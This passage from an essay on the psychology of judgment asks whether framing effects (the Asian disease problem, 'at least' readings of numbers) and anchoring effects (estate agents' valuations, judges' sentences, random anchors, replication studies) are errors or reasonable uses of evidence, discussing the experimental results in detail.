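David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, gives such a reason in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015). He objects to what he calls the "proof by arithmetic" that the two versions are equivalent. They are equivalent only if exactly 200 people live and exactly 400 die, but people often use a number as a minimum. If you ask whether I have $20 to lend you and I say yes, I may well have $50.

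If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, as many as 600 may live. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, no more than 200 can live. A reader might think every number the wording allows is equally likely, which is one of the possibilities Yeo considers for a medical case in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*. She would then expect the certain option to save 400 people in the "saved" version and 100 in the "die" version, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. It would therefore be sensible for her to choose the certain option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version.

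For someone who wants to save as many people as possible on average, even a faint suspicion that the certain option will save more than 200 would be enough reason to choose it. Both options as stated save 200 people on average, so if she sees a one-in-ten chance that the certain option will save another 20, its average is higher by two lives.

Mandel tested the idea with a story about 600 people stranded in a war zone. After participants had chosen, he asked them how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of those who had read the usual incomplete descriptions, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. With complete descriptions, 24% answered "at least" and 59% "exactly", and the effect vanished. Kühberger's discovery may therefore be partly due to complete descriptions making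 it clear that the numbers were exact.

People also interpret a number differently when they know the reason for it. In another of Mandel's studies, participants learned that there were only 200 doses of vaccine. Most then took "200 people will be saved" as a maximum (71%) and "400 people will die" as a minimum (64%), which makes the two versions equivalent. Jou, Shanteau and Harris found in 1996 that the framing effect disappears when people get this kind of explanation.

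The most direct test is to put the word "exactly" before the number. When Mandel did this, 59% chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 43% in the "die" version, compared with 58% and 26% without the word. The gap between the two versions fell from 32 points to 16. But each condition had only about 38 people, so the margin of error on that 16-point reduction is about 31 points either way.

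Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each condition and reported the results in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. They found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using the word in a yearly classroom demonstration. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 25% in the "die" version.

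Fisher reports Mandel's reply that his results don't differ significantly from those of Simmons and Nelson. That is true, but it follows from how small his experiment was, which also means it can't show that the effect goes away. Mandel also noticed that Simmons and Nelson's participants answered much the same whether they read "exactly" or "at least", which is odd if they were reading carefully.

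Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) used Mandel's own wording, added instructions and questionnaires to make sure people took the numbers as exact, and still found the framing effect. They also doubted Mandel's participants' reports of how they had read the numbers. People who are asked what "200" meant just after choosing the certain option may pick whichever answer makes their choice look sensible.

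In a 2022 experiment, Berry Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about how people had read the number. 79% said they had read it as exact, and those people showed a framing effect too. *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) describes this result and adds new experiments in German. When the options included the German word for "exactly", 51.9% chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 34.6% in the "die" version.

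Their second experiment compared "at most" with "up to", which both set a maximum. If people cared only about how many might live, either phrase should make the certain option less attractive in the "saved" version and more attractive in the "die" version. "At most" did so, reversing the usual pattern, but "up to" left the pattern in place. Claus and Walch explain that "at most 200 people will be saved" turns attention to those who won't be, while "up to 200" keeps it on those who will. People evidently responded to the tone of the phrase as well as to the range of numbers it allowed.

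Similar effects with money are another problem for Mandel. McKenzie and colleagues, who don't think that framing effects are generally irrational, nevertheless find an "at least" reading implausible there. Kühberger describes a typical design. One person receives $6 and chooses between losing $4 for certain and a two-thirds chance of losing it all. Another starts with nothing and chooses between $2 for certain and a one-third chance of $6. Both will end up with $2 if they play safe, and with $6 or nothing if they gamble. Nobody expects an experimenter who says "$4" to take more. In a study of such choices, Kühberger and his co-workers found the usual pattern with both real and imaginary money, except when the sums were small. (The person who starts with $6 does have something to lose, however, so this is not purely a matter of wording.)

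Even participants who read "200" as a minimum may be wrong to do so. Fisher argues that Mandel's defence requires the number to *mean* "at least 200", and linguists disagree about when numbers mean that. Some hold that "200" basically means "at least 200", and that listeners take it as exact because a speaker who knew of more survivors would have mentioned them. Others hold that the exact meaning is more basic. The instruction to treat the estimates as exact favours the exact reading. But the problem accounts for all 600 people under the gamble and only 200 under the certain option, so a reader could fairly infer that nobody knows what will happen to the other 400 if that option is chosen.

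The "at least" reading therefore probably explains some people's choices and excuses fewer of them. Yeo thinks doctors should change how they talk even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that patients read figures this way. They need only add a word or two to say that exactly 10 in 100 patients die, or that 10 die and 90 survive.

### What the wording could recommend

Information leakage has the same difficulty here as with the lung cancer study, because each wording describes both options. McKenzie and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, nobody has shown that speakers tend to say "saved" when the certain option is better and "die" when the gamble is better.

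Kühberger observed that the problem describes the certain option one-sidedly and the gamble completely. A speaker who mentions only the lives that one programme will save, and then adds that the other may save nobody, sounds as though she prefers the first. In the "die" version, she mentions only the deaths under the certain option but says that the gamble may prevent them all, so she sounds as though she prefers the gamble. DeKay's participants chose the gamble most often when the text gave only its good side and only the bad side of the certain option, which is what we would expect if they were listening for such hints.

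An experimenter could easily test whether speakers give such hints by telling people which programme to favour and letting them choose how to describe both programmes, as Sher and McKenzie did with good and bad research teams. Until somebody does this, the idea that speakers give hints has no advantage over the simpler one that people react to whatever good and bad words they see.

### When neither programme is better

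The last defence doesn't look for evidence in the wording. It denies that a rational person must prefer one programme to the other.

Somebody who only wants to save as many people as possible on average can choose either programme in either version without making a mistake, since each saves 200 on average. But if the certain option saved 201 people, she ought to choose it however it was worded. This defence works only when the averages are exactly equal, so it can't cover much, and the project that varied the disease problem in so many ways also included pairs of options with unequal averages.

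More generally, McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's values should be as precise as standard theories of rational choice require. These theories assume that her preferences are complete, so saving some exact number of lives for certain, such as 183, must be just as good to her as a one-third chance of saving all 600. If the certain option saved 184, she would have to prefer it, and if it saved 182, she would have to prefer the gamble. But she may think that a hat is worth more than $10 and less than $20, and have no view about whether she would rather have the hat or $14.

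The same thing happens when she weighs one quality against another. Suppose she is choosing a flat, scores each one for quiet and size, and feels that a point of quiet is worth somewhere between two and three points of size. A flat that scores 5 for quiet and 5 for size is better for her than one that scores 4 and 6, because the second gives up a point of quiet for only one point of size. If the second flat scores 4 and 7.5 instead, it offers two and a half points of size for that point of quiet. That is enough if quiet counts double but too little if it counts triple, so her values don't determine which flat is better.

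In the disease problem, she might be sure that the gamble is better than saving 150 people for certain and worse than saving 250, but have no settled view in between. Since 200 falls inside that range, she can choose the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other without either choice being worse by her own standards. Unlike an exact tie, this would still hold if the certain option saved 210 people. An experiment could test this defence, which predicts that the framing effect should fade once the certain option saves a number outside the range in which people are undecided.

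Conflicting values can also leave a choice open. McKenzie and colleagues recall Sartre's student, torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues that a rational person should be able to frame such a conflict in more than one way. His example is Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can see the killing as obedience to the goddess or as the murder of his child. He knows that both descriptions are true of the same act, and each gives him a different reason.

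One could say the same of the disease problem, where guaranteeing that somebody survives is good and so is keeping open the chance that everybody does. But Bermúdez himself applies his view to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple choices between gambles. Kühberger doubts that it reaches cases like a project with a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure, where the second description adds no reason to the first. The disease problem seems to lie between Bermúdez's cases and Kühberger's. "400 people will die" makes clearer what accepting the certain option involves, but anyone who had thought about "200 people will be saved" would already have known it.

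The main weakness of the argument from incomplete preferences is that it permits the framing effect without explaining it. If people had no preference and picked at random, roughly equal numbers would choose the certain option in both versions. But the wording moved 50 people in every 100 in the original experiment and about 30 in later ones, in the same direction. Something else must explain this, whether it is prospect theory's reference points or the one-sided description of the certain option. The two kinds of theory can be combined, so that psychology explains which way people go and incomplete preferences explain why this may do no harm. But the defence then covers only people whose values are unsettled, and at least 30 to 50% of participants would have to be in that position. This is plausible for a choice that hardly anyone has had to make, but no experiment described here measured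 it.

A series of choices can do harm even when no single choice does. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this, citing an experiment like the one in which most people picked the worse of two pairs of money choices. The same can happen when lives are at stake. Suppose an official faces two outbreaks that each threaten 600 people. In the first, she can save 195 people for certain or gamble on saving all 600. In the second, she reads that 395 people will certainly die unless she takes the same gamble. If the wording leads her to play safe the first time and gamble the second, she saves 195 people plus anyone the gamble saves. The opposite choices would save 205 plus anyone the gamble saves, so she saves ten fewer people, even if she had no preference between the options in either outbreak.

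She can avoid this by remembering her first choice and sticking to it. In *Choices without preferences* (2025), Sher and colleagues develop a theory of how a rational person chooses when her values don't settle the matter. McKenzie and colleagues draw on it to argue that people protect themselves by carrying an arbitrary first choice into later ones. They also doubt that such finely balanced pairs of gambles often come up outside the laboratory. Forgetting can't have misled Tversky and Kahneman's participants, though, because they had both money choices in front of them at once.

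## Asking prices and prosecutors' demands as anchors

Anchors fit the evidence account best when they come from somebody who may know the answer. The seller of a house has lived in it and has probably taken advice about the price. A prosecutor has read the file and knows what sentences courts have given for similar crimes. Ignoring their numbers would throw away information, so moving towards them isn't in itself a mistake. A defender of the error account has to show that people move too far, or for the wrong reason.

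### An asking price in Tucson

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had dozens of estate agents look round one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. Plous describes the design in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Official appraisers had valued one house at $74,900 and the other at $135,000. Each agent had 20 minutes in the house and a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including the prices of nearby houses that were for sale or had recently sold. Packets for the same house differed only in the asking price, which was 11 or 12% below the official valuation, 4% below it, 4% above it, or 11 or 12% above it.

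For the dearer house, the agents' average estimates were:

| Asking price in the packet | Agents' valuation | Lowest offer they would accept as the seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

The highest asking price was $30,000 above the lowest, and the valuation rose by $14,550 between them, or 49% of the difference. Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index. It is 0% if the anchor has no effect and 100% if estimates move as far as the anchor does. The 49% is rough, because nearly all the rise came between the two lowest prices. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for estate agents. Northcraft and Neale also gave the task to students, and the asking price influenced them too.

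The agents didn't seem to know how much the asking price had affected them. Only one in ten mentioned it among their three main considerations.

### How far an asking price should move a valuation

Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $130,000 and then learns that the seller wants $150,000. Both figures are estimates of the same thing, and both may be wrong. If their errors are independent of each other and follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule tells her to take a weighted average:

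revised estimate = own estimate + *w* × (anchor − own estimate)

*w* = *s*<sub>own</sub>² ÷ (*s*<sub>own</sub>² + *s*<sub>anchor</sub>²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of each figure's error, roughly how far out it tends to be. The less she trusts her own estimate, the larger *w* becomes and the further she should move. If asking prices are typically out by $10,000, the formula gives these results:

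| Typical error of the buyer's own estimate | Weight on the asking price (*w*) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20% | $134,000 |
| $10,000 | 50% | $140,000 |
| $20,000 | 80% | $146,000 |
| $30,000 | 90% | $148,000 |

The anchoring index equals the weight a buyer gives the asking price, so an index of 49% is about right for someone who thinks that price is as accurate as her own valuation. A buyer who knows almost nothing about house prices should give the asking price nearly all the weight, provided it is an honest estimate.

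An asking price usually isn't an unbiased estimate of a house's value, because sellers want a high price. If sellers typically ask for $8,000 more than they think the house is worth, the buyer should treat $150,000 as $142,000. Giving this equal weight with her own estimate of $130,000, she ends up at $136,000 instead of $140,000. If sellers also differ in how much they add, the asking price is a less accurate guide and should get less weight. Suppose this doubles *s*<sub>anchor</sub>². The weight on the asking price then falls from a half to a third, and she ends up at $134,000.

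The Tucson agents do seem to have made the first correction. Their average valuation was below the asking price in every row of the table, even the first, where the asking price was $15,000 below the official valuation. They seem to have discounted out of habit, expecting sellers to ask too much.

It is less clear that the agents gave the corrected price the right weight. The formula assumes independent errors, but sellers usually set their prices by looking at recent sales nearby, which the agents had in their packets. The price could add only what the seller knew and the packet left out. A weight of a half seems rather high for a professional who has just walked round the house, though not absurd.

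The agents' silence about the asking price is a problem for the evidence account, but it doesn't refute it. Plous suggests that some agents may have been reluctant to admit relying on somebody else's figure, and that many were unaware of its influence. Levy would say, as he does of voters, that people can respond to a good reason without recognising it. But an agent who doesn't know that the asking price has shaped her valuation can't correct for it if she learns that the price was a misprint.

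### Sentencing under a prosecutor's demand

Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler (2001) ran the same kind of test on German judges. In their first study, summarised for students in InThinking's *Englich and Mussweiler (2001)*, 19 trial judges with an average of about nine months' experience read the file of a rape case. Some were told that the prosecutor demanded 34 months in prison, and others that the prosecutor demanded 2 months. The first group's average sentence was 28.7 months and the second group's was 18.8, an anchoring index of 31%.

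That is how a judge should respond if she thinks the prosecutor's figure is about one and a half times as unreliable as her own, which seems fair because the prosecutor is the defence's opponent. She also has good reason to doubt her own figure. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that experienced judges who read identical files gave anything from an acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case, and up to 15 months in a shoplifting case where others acquitted. A judge who knew how widely her colleagues disagreed would be unwise to insist on her first estimate.

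The evidence account has more trouble with what happened when the number came from somebody with no legal knowledge. In another study in the series, the person who played the prosecutor was a first-year student of computer science, and experienced trial judges still moved towards the student's demand. In other experiments a journalist asked judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, or than three years, and a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Both times the judges' sentences shifted towards what they had heard. (Englich and her colleagues went on to use numbers that the lawyers knew came from dice.)

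An experienced judge can learn very little from a computer science student's view of the right sentence for a rape, and even less from a heckler's. Under the formula, a source whose typical error is ten times the judge's should get a weight of about 1%.

Experienced judges were also much more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers were, yet the demands swayed both groups equally. This conflicts with the weighted average, since people who are more certain of their own estimates should give less weight to someone else's. One could reply that experience hadn't taught the judges the correct sentence, because nobody ever tells judges whether they got it right. In that case, they were right to move as far as the junior lawyers did, and their mistake was to feel so sure. But it is hard to describe a judge as reasonably deferring to a prosecutor when she believes she hardly needs his opinion.

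Court records fit the experimental results, since judges' sentences closely follow prosecutors' requests. The records are much weaker evidence of anchoring than the experiments, because prosecutors ask for longer sentences when the crime is worse.

### Legal anchors taken together

Most of these experiments were small. Englich and Mussweiler's three studies had 19, 44 and 16 participants. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. On average, decisions by people who saw a high number differed from those of people who saw a low one by 0.91 standard deviations. When the comparison was with people who saw no number, the difference was 0.58. Allowing for unpublished studies with weaker results reduced these differences to 0.62 and 0.40, which are still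 substantial.

Their comparisons between kinds of anchor and kinds of participant are more useful for testing the evidence account:

| Average effect, in standard deviations | High number against low number | Number against no number |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Legal professionals | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Numbers irrelevant to the case | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Numbers from a party to the case | 1.08 | 0.57 |

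All the differences between kinds of anchor are in the direction the evidence account predicts, but they are small and none is statistically reliable. Irrelevant numbers, which here include awards in unrelated cases and figures that participants were legally required to disregard, had most of the effect that relevant numbers had.

Two sets of experiments varied the number's relevance directly, which is a cleaner test than comparing different studies. In Glöckner and Englich's experiments, the judgments of people who saw high and low numbers differed by 1.49 standard deviations when the number was relevant and 0.74 when it was not. In those by Reyna and colleagues, the gap was 0.93 for a meaningful number and 0.54 for a meaningless one. Making the number uninformative therefore removed roughly half of the effect. Each of these gaps comes from only 44 people, so the proportion could easily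 be much higher or lower.

Chapman and Bornstein (1996) found that a larger damages claim led mock jurors to award more without making them think that the plaintiff had suffered more. This suggests that the jurors did not treat the claim as evidence of the harm. They could still have treated it as evidence of how much courts award for such harm, since jurors may have a clear idea of how badly somebody was hurt but no idea what the usual award is.

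That answer works less well for legal caps on damages. A cap limits what a jury may award and is meant to keep awards down. But when jurors would otherwise have awarded much less than the cap, hearing about it tends to raise their awards. A juror might reason that the legislature probably wouldn't have set a limit of $500,000 unless awards sometimes came near it. But that is evidence about the worst cases, and it gives her little information about the case she is deciding.

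### Precise numbers and people who choose them

If people treat an anchor as a message, how the sender expresses it should matter. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes being no more exact than they have grounds for and the occasion requires. So somebody who says "$29.75" seems to know more than somebody who says "about $30". A precise number therefore suggests a smaller *s*<sub>anchor</sub> and deserves more weight in the weighted average.

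Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 Americans to estimate what a shop pays for a DVD drive that it sells for either $29.75 or $30. When the price came from the retailer, estimates averaged $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. Other participants chose three shops from a list, and a computer program then appeared to work out the average price. Their estimates averaged $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, a trivial difference. An average of three prices will often end in odd cents, so its precision isn't evidence that anyone knows the cost.

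*Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) offers an earlier explanation that can't account for this result. It proposes that a precise number makes people think in smaller units, so the same number of mental steps moves their estimates less far from it. If so, a price of $29.75 should keep estimates equally close to it whether it comes from a computer or a retailer. However, the experiment had fewer than 30 people in each group, and the difference between the retailer and the computer was only just statistically significant.

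Precision also mattered only when it was relevant. Zhang and Schwarz told some students that the basketball player LeBron James, fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made 50.2% of his shots, and told others that he made 50%. Students who read 50.2% guessed that the eighth-ranked player made 47.3%, against 41.0% for those who read 50%. The extra decimal made no reliable difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th, presumably because a fifth of a percentage point is no help in estimating the accuracy of someone a hundred places lower.

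In a follow-up, students who heard nothing about James guessed 42% for the player ranked 108th, while those who knew James's figure of 50% guessed about 33%. Knowing it moved their estimates away from 50% because they reasoned that if James, the fifth-best player, misses half his shots, the 108th must be much worse. People can evidently reason from a number when they know how it bears on the question.

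In the earlier *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people had more confidence in estimates given in finer units, such as days instead of years. The effect disappeared when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or ignorant of the subject. This matches the third prediction of the evidence account and supports that account better than the framing result in which Leong's students gave a computer's random choice of words as much weight as a recruiter's.

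But in these experiments, the source of a number changed only the extra influence of its precision. The number itself still influenced people whoever supplied it, and this was reasonable, since a shop's price is evidence of its costs even if a computer reports it. So the experiments show that people are sensitive to who chose a number and why, but not that this is the only reason numbers influence them.

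Sellers can also exploit the inference. Columbia Business School describes research in which people who received a precise opening offer thought the other side was better informed and conceded more. But anyone can add odd dollars to a price without doing any research, so a buyer should not read much into them. Few sellers seem to be doing this so far, since only 2% of the homes that the researchers looked at on the property website Zillow had a precise asking price.

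The broadest survey of anchoring research, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results from many fields. Estimates made after high and low anchors differed by an average of 0.83 standard deviations, and the difference remained large after correction for publication bias. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was random or measured something different from what people were estimating. This supports the idea that part of the effect depends on people seeing the anchor as relevant.

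### What a well-informed person does with an anchor

The weighted average predicts that the same person should resist anchors on subjects she knows and yield to them on subjects she doesn't. *Knowledge matters* (Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann, 2013) supports this prediction. Participants from the United States and India tended to be less influenced by anchors in questions about their own country than in questions about the other one. Anchors also had less effect on the topics a given person knew better than on those she knew less well. Giving people information about a subject reduced the effect too, so the knowledge itself seems to be responsible, rather than some other trait of knowledgeable people.

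Smith and Windschitl, in *Resisting anchoring effects*, distinguished metric knowledge, a general sense of how large the numbers in a field are, from mapping knowledge, which is knowing how the items in it rank. Someone with only mapping knowledge may know that Brazil has more people than Argentina but be unsure whether either has 20 million or 200 million. Only metric knowledge reduced anchoring, which is reasonable because metric knowledge makes a person's own estimate of a number more certain.

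This may explain why expertise protects judges and estate agents so little. Judges can rank crimes by seriousness better than most people, but the very wide spread of sentences they give for a single case suggests that they have no firm scale for turning seriousness into months. Jurors have even more trouble turning it into dollars. Estate agents are harder to excuse, because they price houses for a living and the Tucson agents had a packet listing many local sales.

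Being familiar with a topic doesn't always give people this kind of knowledge either. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous asked more than 2,000 people about the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who were first asked whether the chance was more or less than 1% gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, and those first asked about 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues made no clear difference. There was no record of nuclear wars to estimate from, so even well-read people had little evidence to weigh against the number in the question.

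All of this agrees with the evidence account but, as with ballot order and wording, it doesn't rule out the error account.

### Numbers too extreme to believe

Suppose the asking price in the earlier example were $1 million. Under the formula as it stands, a buyer who weights her own estimate and the asking price equally should raise her estimate from $130,000 to $565,000. No sensible buyer would, because she would conclude that the figure was a mistake or a joke. The formula leaves out her doubt about whether the asking price is evidence of value.

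To put it in, suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the price is a misprint, which could be any figure up to $1 million. Her own estimate and genuine asking prices are both typically out by $10,000. As the price gets further from her estimate, a misprint becomes the likelier explanation:

| Asking price | Chance that it is genuine | How far she should raise her estimate of $130,000 |
|---|---|---|
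| $150,000 | 99% | $9,900 |
| $170,000 | 82% | $16,500 |
| $190,000 | 3% | $900 |

A person who uses anchors as evidence should move her estimate further as the anchor gets more extreme, but only up to a point, after which she should hardly move it at all.

In experiments that George Quattrone and his colleagues ran in 1984, which Plous describes, absurd anchors raised people's estimates just as much as more plausible high ones. The researchers asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, and whether the Beatles had made more or fewer than 100,025 top-ten records. The effect grew with the size of the anchor and then levelled off. If people were treating anchors as evidence, it should have fallen back towards zero, because nobody could have taken 558 degrees for a hint about the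 weather.

The evidence from legal settings is less clear. Some researchers have reported a boomerang effect, in which a plaintiff who asks for an outrageous sum loses credibility and gets less. Others, including Chapman and Bornstein, found that awards kept rising even with extremely high claims. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, the highest quarter of anchors had an effect of 0.19 standard deviations relative to seeing no number, compared with 0.59 for the middle half. The evidence account predicts this pattern, but the lower figure comes from only five comparisons, and the difference could be due to chance. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that plaintiffs gain by asking for a great deal, as long as the amount isn't absurd.

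## Anchors known to be random

Unlike a spectator's shout of "Give him five years!", a number from a wheel or a pair of dice reflects nobody's opinion about the case. People often fail to ignore such numbers, which makes random anchors the hardest case for the evidence account.

### A wheel, a pair of dice and a social security number

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number from 0 to 100, and asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. The median estimate was 25% among people whose number was 10 and 45% among people whose number was 65. Paying for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

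The participants watched the wheel produce the number, so they had no obvious reason to think it meant anything. They didn't know that Tversky and Kahneman had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, as Kahneman later explained in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Anyone who suspected the experimenters of choosing the number would have been right, but it still wasn't a hint, because the experimenters gave some people the low number and others the high one.

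The anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, which gives an anchoring index of 36%. Under the formula for combining two estimates, a person who moves 36% of the way toward the wheel's number is treating the wheel as a source whose typical error is only about a third larger than her own.

In Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), German legal professionals read about a case of shoplifting, threw two dice, and wrote down the total as the prosecutor's demand in months of prison. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. The sentences the participants then chose averaged about eight months after a 9 and about five months after a 3, although they could tell that the prosecutor hadn't chosen the number. In another of the paper's studies, the instructions stated that the demand had been set at random,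 and sentences still moved towards it.

These results can be compared with those for prosecutors and for the computer science student who played one. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that the student's demands of 34 and 12 months led to sentences almost eight months apart.

| Where the number came from | The two anchors | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor | 2 and 34 months | 31% |
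| A computer science student playing the prosecutor | 12 and 34 months | about 36% |
| Loaded dice | 3 and 9 months | over 40% |
| A rigged wheel | 10% and 65% | 36% |

The index doesn't fall from the top of the table to the bottom, though it should fall steeply if people gave numbers the weight their sources deserved. The order of the rows is unreliable, because the anchors were further apart in some experiments than in others and the courtroom studies had a few dozen participants at most. But nothing in the table suggests that a prosecutor's opinion had much more influence than a throw of the dice.

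In the best-known experiment on prices, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Each student had a chance of actually buying one product on the basis of one of these answers.

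A social security number isn't drawn from a hat, but its last digits have nothing to do with the price of wine, and the students must have known that. Even so, those with high digits offered much more:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers | Approximate anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 49% |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 32% |
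| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 24% |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 22% |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 21% |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 14% |

(The index assumes that the digits were evenly spread, so that the top fifth averaged about 80 more than the bottom fifth. Each fifth contained only about 11 students.)

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which product was worth more to them but not how much either was worth. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, and suggest that a shopper has only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she is first offered the average wine at $25, her range doesn't determine whether she accepts. If she does, for whatever reason, she has a precedent and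 will reason that the rare wine must be worth more than $25.

### What the question itself might suggest

Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to be relevant, and participants expect the same of experimenters. In the 1990s the psychologist Norbert Schwarz argued that many apparent biases arise because participants assume that whatever the experimenter mentions bears on the question, when the experimenter has deliberately mentioned something that doesn't. "Is it more or less than 65%?" would be a strange question if the answer were 3%, so a participant may infer that 65% is at least worth considering.

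This is a good defence of people when the experimenter has picked the anchor. It is much weaker when they watch a wheel pick the number, because the speaker then hasn't chosen it. The defence still has some force, because Tversky and Kahneman also instructed people to reach their estimates by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. A participant who took the instruction seriously had to start from 10 or 65, and might reasonably have wondered why anyone would tell her to start from a useless number. Similarly, the lawyers had to write down their dice total as a prosecutor's demand.

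A participant who suspects that the wheel's number is a hint should not move at all if it is meaningless, and should move at most all the way to it if it is a hint. Overall, then, the fraction of the way she moves should be no larger than the probability she gives to its being a hint. To move 36% of the way, she would have to think it at least 36% likely to be a hint, even if she would trust a hint completely. If she would give a hint the same weight as her own estimate, she would have to think it 72% likely.

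Some people do have suspicions of this kind. Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson (1999) also used social security digits as anchors, and about a third of their participants said they had thought the number was informative. If those participants had taken the digits as the exact answer and everyone else had ignored them, the index would have been about 33%, enough to account for the effect on five of the six products in the table above. But it is hard to believe that a third of MIT's business students thought their social security digits gave the exact value of a bottle of wine.

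Ariely and colleagues tested this objection with unpleasant noises, which have no shop price that a number could suggest. In one experiment, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. After that, everyone stated the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and a computer carried out some of the deals. People who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and people who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. The gap remained after nine rounds, when the participants knew the noise very well.

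Some participants might have thought that a higher price meant a greater risk to their hearing. So in the next experiment, 90 people turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a price, with 678 becoming $6.78, and listened for up to ten minutes. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55.

In another experiment, 44 people heard three different noises, each with a different price. Some saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and others saw 90, 50 and 10. If people took each price as information about the noise that came with it, the first group should have asked for more for the last noise, which came with the 90-cent price. If they took all three prices as evidence about noises in general, the two groups should have asked for the same amount. Instead, the group that started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the last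 noise, and the group that started with 10 cents asked for 45. The first price mattered most, which is hard to reconcile with people gathering evidence but easy to explain if they were trying to be consistent with their first answer.

### Which results have held up

Anchoring in general is one of the most secure findings in psychology. The 36 teams in the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions, about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. On each question, high and low anchors produced estimates more than one standard deviation apart, a bigger effect than in the original experiment.

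But those anchors were not random. Participants read, for example, that the distance to New York was longer than 1,500 miles or that it was shorter than 6,000 miles. Both statements are true, so each gave participants evidence about the distance. The Many Labs result is therefore good evidence that anchoring exists, but it does little to show that people follow numbers they know to be meaningless.

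The evidence is much weaker for incidental numbers, which people see but are not asked to consider. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected a phone to sell better in one region if it was called P97 than if it was called P17. According to the blog Replication Index, a large replication found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Meta-analyses of the published studies find more support for the effect, even after correcting for publication bias, but a single large study that will be published whatever its result is usually more reliable.

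This failure is good news for the evidence account. A number in a product's name isn't advice about sales, and people seem to treat it accordingly. (The failure is also what one would expect if anchoring requires people to compare the number with the thing they are estimating, whatever the reason.)

Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), repeated the price experiment with the 30-second scream. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than people who had considered 10 cents, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The difference in the original experiment was about 50%. Maniadis and colleagues presented their result as a failure to replicate.

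Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, disagreed, writing that the replication's results were too noisy to distinguish no effect from one larger than the original. Nearly half of the new participants' prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had almost no room to pull them down. They seem right, and the replication shows little more than that the original effect may have been exaggerated.

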